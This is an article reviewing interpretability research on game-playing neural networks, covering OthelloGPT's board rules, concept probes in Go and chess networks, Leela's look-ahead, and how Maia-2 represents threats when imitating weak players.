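Suppose Black has just played A4 and trapped white discs on B4 and C4 between A4 and a black disc on D4. A4, B4 and C4 now all hold black discs, which count as "yours" because it is White's turn, so the rule is right. But the rule applies regardless of the discs' color or whether D4 is occupied. If Black played A4 to capture discs along a diagonal and D4 is empty, B4 and C4 stay white, and the rule shifts both squares in the wrong direction.

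Lin and colleagues found that the network usually recovers from such mistakes. It takes more layers to compute the contents of B4 and C4, but the later layers get them right. Across many games, the board that a probe decodes often changes back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if rules keep correcting each other.

The corrections can work by addition, because the layers' results add up and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them. The score for "C4 is yours" is the sum of the weights of all the rules that apply. The table shows how this might work after Black plays A4, with White's discs on B4 and C4 before the move. Only the rule about A4 comes from Lin and colleagues; the other rules and all the weights are invented.

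| Rule affecting C4 | If D4 is black | If D4 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied | +2 | +2 |
| C4 was white before the move | −1 | −1 |
| D4 is black | +2 | does not apply |
| D4 is empty | does not apply | −3 |
| Total | +3, so "yours" | −2, so "mine" |

Enough partial rules combined can be far more reliable than any single rule. If 15 rules were each right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 99.6 percent of the time, which happens to match the accuracy of the linear probes on this network. Real rules share some errors, so the network would need more rules, better ones, or ones that correct particular mistakes.

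Whether such a collection counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition. A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs many local checks in sequence. If a computer ran all the checks at once, they would look like unrelated rules, even though a few lines of code had generated them. On this view, what matters is whether a short description covers all the network's rules. If the rule for A4 has a counterpart for every row and column, the network has in effect learned one general rule and stored many copies of it, but if some counterparts are missing, it has learned only part of the rule.

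### From the board to a legal move

Local rules also seem to turn the finished board into predicted moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each made up of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own discs at the far end. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers cover 75 percent of the patterns, or 91 percent under a looser standard.

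When the researchers switched off these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5 percent, while other moves hardly changed. In the last layer, switching them off raised the probability by 15 percent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer evens out the probabilities because all legal moves were equally likely in the training games. Training on human games would not encourage this, since people play some legal moves more often than others.

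Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether a certain square is empty. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's accuracy stayed high when they replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, but fell greatly when they removed those neurons.

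Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. For each square, they chose a pattern that made a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to it. They then compared positions containing this pattern with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the center of the board, the move lost more than 90 percent of its probability in 34 percent of positions with the chosen pattern, but only 8 percent of those with a different one. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. In the other two thirds of positions with the chosen pattern, the move kept more of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it.

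The trees describe only some of the network's computation. More than half of the neurons in the sixth layer did not fit a short rule well. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar (2025), who found circuits that track changes of ownership across the whole board and do not follow local rules.

The results nevertheless suggest that this network both keeps one board and applies many rules. The neurons that detect legal moves respond to the contents of squares, whichever moves put the discs there. Trees fitted to the board that probes decoded from the network worked about as well as trees fitted to the true board. The network seems to use one set of rules to work out the board from the moves, and another to work out the legal moves from the board. This would explain both its near-perfect consistency and the success of interventions on its board.

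All of this evidence comes from the random-game network. A network trained on human games may have the same kinds of rules but with more gaps. That would fit the championship network's failures after detours, but nobody has shown which rules it lacks.

### What happens after an illegal move

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examines how the random-game network handles three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one that traps nothing, and making a move that would have been legal for the other player. The total probability that the network gave to illegal moves stayed low but grew during the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. The 0.01 percent error rate that Li and colleagues found is consistent with this because it counts only the network's top prediction.

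Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of violation. Cao and colleagues then tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples. They measured how far the activation vector z moved from one turn to the next, d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖, and compared this distance with its usual value at that point in legal games. The distance tended to shrink after an illegal move. A detector based on this change scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Applying the detector to the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the figure to 75 percent.

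These results show that an illegal move leaves a trace in the activations, but not how the network detects it. A program with either a complete board or a collection of separate rules could distinguish the same three violations. Cao and colleagues also did not test whether the trace affects the network's predictions. The rise in illegal moves late in the game could likewise come from rules that fail in rare positions or from the less accurate board that probes find at that stage.

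### Networks trained on the exact state

If networks learn the board only as far as it helps them predict moves, training them on the board itself might remove the gaps. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) used 10 million human games from Lichess to train networks to output the complete board state and two move counters after every move. These networks learned from the correct state of the game rather than from the player's next move, so they are not imitation-trained.

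Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent architectures: SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network carries a summary of the game forward and updates it after each move, somewhat as a blindfold player does. The recurrent networks did much better than the transformer at the two smaller sizes, about 3 and 8 million weights. The next table gives the share of positions for which the largest networks, with 35 to 43 million weights, got every detail right.

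| Largest networks | Human games | Random games cut to human lengths | Full-length random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four architectures | 99.99% | 99.03% | About 80% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.95–99.99% | 98.71% | 61.19% |
| Weakest of the four | 99.95% | 96.60% | 61.19% |

On new human games, the four architectures had nearly the same error rate, at most 0.05 percent. On random games of the same lengths, their error rates rose to between 1 and 3.4 percent. Networks about half as large had a wider gap, scoring 99.85 to 99.94 percent on human games and 92.51 to 98.06 percent on random ones. A network can therefore score highly on human games without fully learning the rules, even when it is trained on the exact state. If an imitation-trained network has a similar gap, its training objective may not be the only cause.

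The much lower scores on full-length random games are partly due to the games' length. Gated DeltaNet came second on shortened random games but last on full-length ones. Some errors may not involve the pieces, because one wrong counter makes the whole answer wrong. Networks that have seen few very long games have had little practice with high move numbers.

### Which failures would separate a model from a player?

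Chess experts remember random positions much worse than real ones, so a drop in accuracy on random games does not by itself distinguish a network from a person. But a player who can see a strange position can still work out which moves are legal, so a blindfold player would be a fairer comparison.

Sensitivity to move order would be more revealing. Two players looking at the same Othello board should agree on its legal moves, however the discs got there. A blindfold player might not, but usually because they forgot or misheard a particular move, which should seldom happen after only three moves. A network would be making a different kind of mistake if it accepted C4 after C5, C6, D6 but rejected it after D6, C6, C5, which produces the same board.

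Such a test has to measure which moves the model treats as legal, not which moves it prefers. A chess player may choose different moves in the same position depending on the order of moves that led to it, because one order leads into a familiar opening or reveals something about the opponent. A model trained to imitate human players should reproduce these differences. Vafa and colleagues' compression test counts any move given less than 1 percent probability as rejected, so it cannot distinguish these differences from confusion about the board in such a model.

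The location of a network's errors could also help show whether it keeps one consistent board or applies many partial rules. A player who understands how discs are trapped can apply the idea to any line, though they may overlook a long diagonal more often than a short row. A network with separate rules for separate squares could get A4 right and fail on its mirror image, A5. Researchers could reflect or rotate whole Othello games and check whether the network still predicts the corresponding moves. Errors that depended on the particular square would suggest missing rules, while errors that depended on the type of line would resemble a player's oversights.

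## Do the models represent threats, evaluations and future moves?

Besides knowing where every piece stands, a chess player has to notice threats, such as an attack on f7, judge who is better and consider what could happen next. A chess network trained on human games represents simple threats well, but forks and pins less clearly. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, also encodes many concepts that human players use, so finding such a concept in a model trained on human games does not show that the model learned it from people. The evidence that a network can represent its own later moves comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that did not learn from human play either.

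### From piece placement to concepts

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) defines a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. One such function gives 1 if White has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Another gives an engine's score for the safety of White's king. The labels can come from short rules, a chess engine or what human reviewers wrote about a position. The researcher then fits a probe to the activations, as for piece placement.

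AlphaZero has 16,384 activations in each layer, and McGrath and colleagues had at most 100,000 positions for training each probe. A probe with that many weights could easily fit accidental patterns. They therefore chose the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

where zₙ is the activation vector for position n and cₙ is its label. The first part is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (For yes-or-no concepts, the probe's output first passes through a function that turns it into a probability.) As a check, they also fitted probes to random numbers instead of real labels.

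Derived quantities call for another baseline too: the same probe fitted to the raw board. Material balance is a weighted sum of the pieces, so a linear probe can compute it from the raw board without any help from the network. Attacks are harder. White's queen can attack f7 from h5 if g6 is empty, or from f3 if the squares between are empty. Suppose that f4 and f5 are empty, so that only g6 and f6 matter:

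| Queen on | g6 | f6 | Does the queen attack f7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h5 | empty | occupied | Yes |
| f3 | occupied | empty | Yes |
| h5 | occupied | empty | No |
| f3 | empty | occupied | No |

A linear probe adds one number for the queen's square, one for g6 and one for f6. The two "yes" rows together contain the same entries as the two "no" rows, so the two pairs have the same total score. The probe therefore cannot give both "yes" rows a higher score than both "no" rows. If a linear probe succeeds on a network's activations but fails on the raw board, the network must have combined some of the information about the pieces.

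### What Go reviewers mention

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) takes its labels from human commentary on Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The commentary came from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of players rated below them. The paper used 9,524 games with 458,182 comments, which had a median length of 14 words.

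For each position, they recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment. They also wrote rules to detect four patterns on the board itself: walls, eyes, cuts and ladders. A wall, for example, was a row or column of at least four adjacent stones of one colour.

Tomlin and colleagues compared a network trained to predict moves from 228,000 human games, which played at about 1900 Elo on an online server, with ELF OpenGo, which learned by playing against itself. For each term, they fitted a linear probe to the raw board and to each layer. They measured each probe's success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random position whose comment contains the term higher than a random one whose comment does not. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows a selection of terms, each at its best layer.

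| Term | Rough meaning | Human-game network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Reading | Calculating a sequence of moves | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Wall | Stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
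| Overplay | Overly aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were easier to predict than 60 ordinary control words, and easier to predict from the trained human-game network than from the same network with random weights. Probes for the terms did best in the middle and later layers, while probes for the four patterns did best in the early ones. The networks therefore seem to compute something related to the reviewers' vocabulary that is not easy to read directly from the board.

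Some probes may have scored highly by detecting something that correlates with a word rather than the concept it names. "Fuseki" refers to the opening, so a probe that detected only the number of stones on the board could predict the word fairly well. The control word "opponents" names no particular pattern, yet it scored 0.85 and 0.89 in the two networks, higher than almost all the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words correlate with certain Go concepts.

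The average AUC was 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms, but 0.96 and 0.98 for the four patterns. Much of this difference comes from the comments, since reviewers often leave out what both players know and sometimes mention things that did not happen in the game. A probe for the pattern "wall" tests whether the network represents a row of stones, while a probe for the word "wall" also tests whether it represents what makes the row worth mentioning. The word probe comes closer to testing for what people think about, but the comments reflect the reviewer's thinking rather than the player's. A reviewer who writes "overplay" may be pointing out something the player missed.

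The self-play network scored higher than the human-game network on 24 of the reviewers' 30 terms, and lower on only two, "fuseki" and "reading". We would expect the opposite if training on human games made a network's concepts more human. But the differences were mostly small, and the two networks' scores were closely correlated (0.97). Tomlin and colleagues caution that the networks also differed in playing strength and input. For example, the human-game network received the number of empty points next to each group, while the self-play network received part of the game's history.

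Ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, were the hardest pattern to decode from either network. The human-game network also often played them incorrectly. Tomlin and colleagues note that human players rarely play a ladder out because they can usually predict who will win it. Human game records therefore contain few complete ladders for a network to learn from. This may partly explain the network's weakness, although ladders are a known problem for self-play programs too.

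### Checks, forks and pins in a chess network

Karvonen and colleagues also tested for tactical concepts in the chess network trained on 16 million human games. They used rule-based labels and activations taken after the sixth layer of the eight-layer version, always with White to move. The table gives F1 scores for linear probes and for the single sparse-autoencoder feature that best matched each concept, along with results for a network with random weights.

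| Concept | Probe, trained | Probe, random | Best feature, trained | Best feature, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| White can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Squares that Black threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| White can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| White has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
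| White can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The probe's perfect score for check only requires the network to retain a character it has just received, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, as in Bxc3+. The notation does not mark the checks that White could give next, so the probe's score of 0.93 for these is better evidence that the network has computed something from the position.

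The results for forks, pins and queen captures are weaker. For example, a probe with an F1 score of 0.67 might find two thirds of the pins, with a third of its detections being false. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the network does not seem to represent these properties linearly, and that it would take further experiments to find out whether it represents them at all.

The choice of layer may also have lowered the scores. Linear probes decode the board position most accurately after this network's sixth layer. If the network first computes where the pieces are and then which of them attack each other, forks and pins might be easier to decode from the seventh layer. The network probably has some information about queen captures, because it has to predict the moves of human players, who seldom pass up a free queen.

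The autoencoder features give similar results, but some of their scores are misleading. The best feature for "White can give check" had an F1 score of 0.54 in the trained network and 0.52 in the random one. A classifier that always answers "yes" scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of positions in which "yes" is correct. If White can give check in 35 percent of positions, that score is 0.52, so a feature that is nearly always active could reach it without detecting anything. The scores for forks (0.38 against 0.07) and queen captures (0.48 against 0.09) are low but well above those for the random network.

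Some features were quite specific. One was active when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. Another responded to moves that block a check on a diagonal and leave the blocking piece pinned. These examples show that at least some tactical relations have their own directions in the activations. But Karvonen and colleagues found these features by inspection, and the examples don't show how often the network detects a rook's threat to a queen.

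The experiment lacks a probe fitted to the true board. The probe for Black's threatened squares scores 0.82 even when the network has random weights, and a linear probe given the position of every piece might score much higher. Without this comparison, the result shows that the network has learned something relevant, but not how much it has learned beyond piece placement.

### The same concepts without human games

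AlphaZero is a control because it learned entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. During play, a search program uses these outputs to examine many sequences of moves, and the network learns from the moves the search selects. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search.

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and labelled them with concepts. Some came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a chess engine with handwritten rules for judging king safety, mobility, threats and so on. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They fitted probes at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in its training, using the raw input for comparison.

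Many of the concepts were easier to predict from the trained network than from its input. From the tenth layer on, a linear probe accounted for more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation. Probes also detected whether White could capture the queen and whether the opponent was threatening mate. Accuracy for mate threats rose throughout the network, and McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead.

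AlphaZero's representations only partly matched human concepts. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall threat score poorly, though they detected particular threats accurately. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may evaluate threats differently, or may spread the information over more activations than a sparse probe can use. Several pawn concepts were also hard to decode. Material imbalance was easier to decode from early layers than from later ones.

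McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White too strongly, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't have to account for such captures, because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. The same method could test whether an imitation-trained model shares human errors. If a probe's errors were concentrated in positions that people also misjudge, that would be evidence that it does.

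Given AlphaZero's results, a successful concept probe doesn't by itself show that a model trained on human games learned the concept from people. People and networks both need to track whether a queen is under attack to play chess well, so both may represent it for that reason alone. Tomlin and colleagues' comparison suggests the same for Go. To show that a model learned a concept from people, researchers would need to find a concept that helps to predict human moves but not to win, such as a common misjudgment, in the imitation-trained model but not in a self-play network of similar strength and design.

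Evaluation has received less attention in imitation-trained models. Neither Tomlin and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues used labels for which player has the better position. Maia, a family of networks trained on human chess games, estimates this only because its developers trained it to predict the winner as well as the next move. It would be more revealing to test whether a network trained only to predict moves also forms an evaluation. Human players choose differently when they are winning and losing, so an evaluation would help the network predict their moves.

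### Representing a later move

McGrath and colleagues' result for mate threats concerns only the next move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied whether Leela, an engine similar to AlphaZero, represents moves further ahead. They tested only the network that proposes moves, without the search program. The network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It learned from the results of searches by an earlier version, so its training data reflected look-ahead by a machine.

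In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. A network could find the sacrifice because similar ones often work, or because it represents the rook's later move to h4. Leela is well suited to distinguishing these explanations because it keeps a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares.

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles that each had one winning line. They removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. They then used activation patching, an intervention that replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input, in this case a slightly altered position in which a different move was best. In each layer, they replaced the vector for one square at a time and measured how much less likely the correct move became.

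Replacing the vector for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. After the tenth layer, it reduced the log-odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Jenner and colleagues also found the most influential square in each puzzle apart from the changed square and the squares of White's two moves. Replacing the vector for that square reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 37 percent.

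Two further experiments suggest how Leela uses this information. One attention head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. Cutting this single connection reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook or a knight. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the relevant heads from passing on information from the square of the second move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested.

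Given the square of White's first move, a probe trained on Leela's activations correctly predicted the square of White's second move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela represents its own later move and uses it to choose the first one.

The result covers only a narrow set of positions. The puzzles were all difficult ones that Leela solved, each with one winning line. In 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, Black's reply landed on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the squares differed. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, as a player does when weighing two candidate moves.

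Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer and alternative lines. Cruz found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and processes more than one sequence of moves, although this depends heavily on the position. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so White's second move is the third in the sequence. If Cruz counts the same way, seven moves means four by one side and three by the other.

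*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and then been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general expectations about good moves, can override look-ahead. Similarly, a human player may work out a good line but make a more familiar move instead. Finding that a network represents a line therefore does not show that it will play that line.

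All three studies examined Leela, which was not trained on human games. A network trained on human games might also learn to look ahead, because players who calculate base their moves on what they find. How far ahead it would need to look is uncertain, since psychologists disagree about how far ahead experts plan. It might instead learn to recognise the positions in which people sacrifice on g6 without representing the mate that follows.

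### Does search help to predict people?

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) found that search made Maia worse at predicting players' moves, although search might be expected to help if players look ahead. Without search, Maia predicted about half of the moves correctly. Adding a small tree search, with ten simulated lines of play, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and running more simulations made no further difference.

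The finding shows only that adding this kind of tree search to Maia's network moved its choices away from human ones, not that people don't search. Tree search favours moves that hold up on further examination, including many the player never considered. It also adds to whatever look-ahead the network may already contain.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also found that giving Maia each player's previous six moves improved its accuracy by about 3 points. Those moves hardly affect which moves are legal, so they probably helped by revealing something about the players, perhaps a plan or simply their style or strength.

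*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) uses search more selectively. Its program, Allie, learned from human games to predict players' moves, how long they think and when they resign. Allie searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. In games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, this reduced the average difference in strength between Allie and its opponents to 49 Elo points, a much smaller gap than with no search or with ordinary tree search.

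Adaptive search therefore helped Allie match its opponents' strength, which is different from predicting their moves, because two players with the same rating can choose different moves in most positions. Allie also predicted moves better than earlier systems, but that improvement is not credited to adaptive search.

Thinking time is a useful addition to the game record because it reflects the player as well as the board. A player who spends three minutes on a move has probably found the position difficult, even if the move itself is ordinary. Allie predicted longer thinking times at critical positions, so it must have some information about which positions make people stop and think. It could get this information by looking ahead, or from simpler signs such as the number of pieces under attack. Probes for threats and future moves, fitted on positions where Allie predicts a long think, could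 help distinguish these two explanations.

### The claim of a 25 percent improvement

If players think in terms of textbook concepts, a program given those concepts directly should predict their moves well. Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) claim a 25 percent improvement from this approach in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*. They turned advice from a chess textbook into small programs that update their state after each move. Five count the moves of different pieces, eight track basic strategies such as controlling the centre or attacking f7, and three track advanced ones such as pinning and trading pieces.

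Skidanov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 5,000 opening phases from games between players rated 1200 to 1600. The classifiers used the state of these programs before and after a possible move to predict whether the player had made it. They were right about 80 to 84 percent of the time. The study reports 47 to 53 percent for a version of Maia retrained on openings.

These figures almost certainly measure different things. Half of the examples in Skidanov and colleagues' balanced data were moves that the player had made, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Maia cannot be that poor at distinguishing likely moves from unlikely ones, and its reported scores are close to those that McIlroy-Young and colleagues found on the much harder task of picking one move from all the legal ones.

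A rough conversion shows how much this matters. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and Maia's first choice is the move played half the time. If we label that choice "played" and every other move "not played", Maia classifies 50 percent of the played moves and about 98 percent of the others correctly, which averages to 74 percent on a balanced test. Its score would probably be higher if it could mark several moves as likely.

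A classifier that is right 83 percent of the time on both played and unplayed moves would wrongly accept about five of the 29 moves that the player did not make in a typical position. That would leave about six candidates, and choosing among them at random would give the player's actual move only about 16 percent of the time. Ranking the candidates by the classifier's scores could improve on this, but the published accuracy is not enough to work out by how much.

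Skidanov and colleagues also tried to predict how often players choose each move, which is closer to Maia's task, but report that they could not match Maia there. The claimed improvement is therefore not supported. Their results show that a few textbook concepts contain useful information about which opening moves people play. The advanced strategies added only about 1 to 2 percentage points for the best overall classifier. Perhaps pins and trades matter less in the opening, as Skidanov and colleagues suggest, or perhaps the simpler features already contain most of the same information.

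### Comparing a network and a player directly

Concept probes compare a network with labels, only some of which come from people. A more direct method would be to show the same positions to a network and to players, then compare the network's activations with measurements of what the players have in mind, but none of these studies did that. Tomlin and colleagues used reviewers' comments, and Allie's training included players' thinking times, but neither study measured what a player was attending to or remembering at a given moment.

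Gaze may be the easiest measurement to use. Activation patching measures how much each square influences the network's move, and an eye tracker records how long a player looks at each square, so researchers could compare the two on the same puzzles. Le Louedec and colleagues' network was trained on gaze recordings, so it cannot show whether a network trained only on moves would rely on the squares players look at.

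Le Louedec and colleagues predicted players' gaze, not their moves. Skidanov and colleagues cite that paper's title for the claim that eye-tracking data improved move prediction by 15 percent, so the figure is unreliable. McGrath and colleagues mention an experiment in which players rated between 1600 and 2000 solved puzzles with the important pieces highlighted. The players' accuracy and speed depended on how the highlighting was chosen. The experiment tests whether the highlighting helps players, not whether it matches what they would have noticed unaided.

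Similarity judgments would reveal more about how players organise positions. Players could rate how alike two positions are, and researchers could check whether the network's activations are also close together for the pairs that players consider similar. Researchers could make the same comparison using recordings of brain activity. Both comparisons would need a self-play network and a count of the pieces that two positions share as baselines, because a match might otherwise reflect only the structure of chess or the obvious resemblance between two boards.

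Researchers could test Maia for look-ahead with the methods that Jenner and colleagues used on Leela, since Maia is based on AlphaZero, which also keeps separate activations for each square. The best positions would be ones where some players found a sacrifice and others of similar strength did not. Asking the players afterwards which line they had expected would show whether those who played the sacrifice had foreseen the mate or only recognised a familiar pattern. Researchers could then use patching to investigate the same question in the network.

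## When a model imitates a weak player, does it miss what that player misses?

A model can predict the blunder 3...Nf6 in the example opening either because it doesn't represent the threat of mate on f7 or because it represents the threat but predicts that weak players will miss it. The best evidence comes from Maia-2, a chess network that takes the players' ratings as input. When it imitates weak players, probes can still find the threats that its predicted moves ignore. But this may be partly a result of how Maia-2 is built, and nobody has checked whether the players it imitates had noticed those threats.

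### A network with a rating setting

The original Maia was a set of nine networks, each trained on games between players of similar strength. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network trained on 169 million games from Lichess. It predicts the next move from the current position and both players' ratings. Ratings fall into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. A researcher can change the rating while keeping the position and the network's weights fixed, so any difference in the activations must come from the rating.

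Unlike Karvonen's networks, Maia-2 receives the complete board state as input, so a probe that found piece placement in it would reveal little. A more interesting probe would test what the network derives from the board at each rating.

Maia-2 first processes the board without using the ratings. This part, the encoder, has 12 convolutional blocks and produces eight vectors. Two transformer layers then combine the vectors, and the ratings affect how they do so. In an attention step, each vector produces a query, which determines how much it draws on the others. Maia-2 changes the queries Q to

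Q* = Q + (a ⊕ o)W

where a and o are learned vectors for the rating categories of the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W is a table of learned weights.

Changing the rating of the player to move altered up to 22 percent of Maia-2's predicted moves, while changing the opponent's rating altered at most 6 percent. The opponent's rating, the closest thing in this network to a belief about the opponent, thus has little influence on the predictions.

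Tang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the rating with a puzzle in which one move gives mate. At a rating of 1100, Maia-2 gave the mating move a probability of 0.22 and gave another move a higher probability. At 1900, the mating move's probability was 0.45. So when Maia-2 "misses" a mate, it predicts that another move is most likely, but it may still predict that more than a fifth of players will find the mate.

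### Evaluation changes with the rating

Tang and colleagues fitted linear probes just before the ratings enter the network, where the rating cannot make any difference, and after the transformer layers. At the later point, probes for Stockfish's evaluation of middlegame positions became more accurate as the rating rose. Accuracy hardly changed for two simpler facts, whether the player to move has both bishops and whether that player can capture the queen.

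The evaluation was also harder to decode after the transformer layers than before them. Tang and colleagues suggest that these layers may adjust for the imperfections of human players. If so, Maia-2 computes a fairly good evaluation for players of every skill level and then loses part of it, and it loses the most when it imitates weak players.

Of the results on Maia-2, this one comes closest to showing that the model shares weak players' errors, since weak players presumably judge positions less accurately too. But the model's evaluation could be less accurate without containing the same mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to ask weak players which side stands better, then check whether the probe at the low rating is wrong about the same positions and in the same direction.

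### The threat remains when the move is a blunder

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) ran Maia-2 at all 11 ratings on positions from Lichess games. They kept the positions where its top move changed from a worse move at low ratings to the engine's best move at high ratings, and never changed back. The top move at the lowest rating also had to be a blunder that reduced the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.15 million positions met these conditions.

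They then wrote rules to label positions with 172 concepts. Of these, 44 cover features such as forks, pins, open files and possible captures. The other 128 concern control of a single square. One of them is true if the player to move has a piece on that square with more attackers than defenders. In the example opening, this is already true of f7 before Black's third move, because the pawn there has two attackers and one defender. Maia-2's training left out the first five moves by each side, so the model never learned from this exact position, but similar threats are common later in the game.

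The concepts are relevant to the blunders. In 93.6 percent of the positions, the high-rating move addressed at least one concept that the low-rating move failed to address. If a piece was under threat, for instance, a move addressed the threat by defending the piece or moving it away.

Jiao and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for each concept, rating and transformer layer. Each concept was present in half of the examples, so guessing would score 50 percent. The probes averaged 96.0 percent accuracy after the first layer and 95.9 percent after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 ratings. Accuracy also stayed high on positions where the low-rating move did not reflect the concept that the probe detected.

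Separate probes could hide a change in how the network represents a concept, because each one is fitted to its own rating. Jiao and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on activations from other ratings. Probes fitted at the highest rating were about 96 percent accurate there and about 93 percent accurate at the lowest, so the representation shifts a little with the rating. This shift is far too small to explain why the network blunders in every one of these positions at the lowest rating.

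### Recovering the best move

Next, Jiao and colleagues tested whether the activations at low ratings contain enough information to choose the best move. They retrained only the output layer, which contains 8.2 percent of the network's weights and turns the last 1,024 activations into a score for each move. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, using activations from all 11 ratings and always with the best move as the correct answer. They left the rest of the network unchanged, so the activations and what a probe can find in them stayed the same.

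In a second experiment, they left the weights unchanged and amplified features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the last transformer layer. They chose the features that best matched a concept, up to 20 of them, and multiplied their strength by 2 to 20. As a control, they did the same with random features. The table shows how often the model's top move was the best move in new positions.

| Rating setting | Original network | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | New output layer |
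|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Jiao and colleagues ran two further controls on the new output layers. In the first, layers trained on activations from the highest rating alone still found the best move 80.0 percent of the time in the lowest band, so their success did not require training on low-rating activations. The second tested the layers on positions chosen for other concepts, where they did worse on average than the original network at every rating from 1200 up. This suggests that the layers are not simply better at chess in general.

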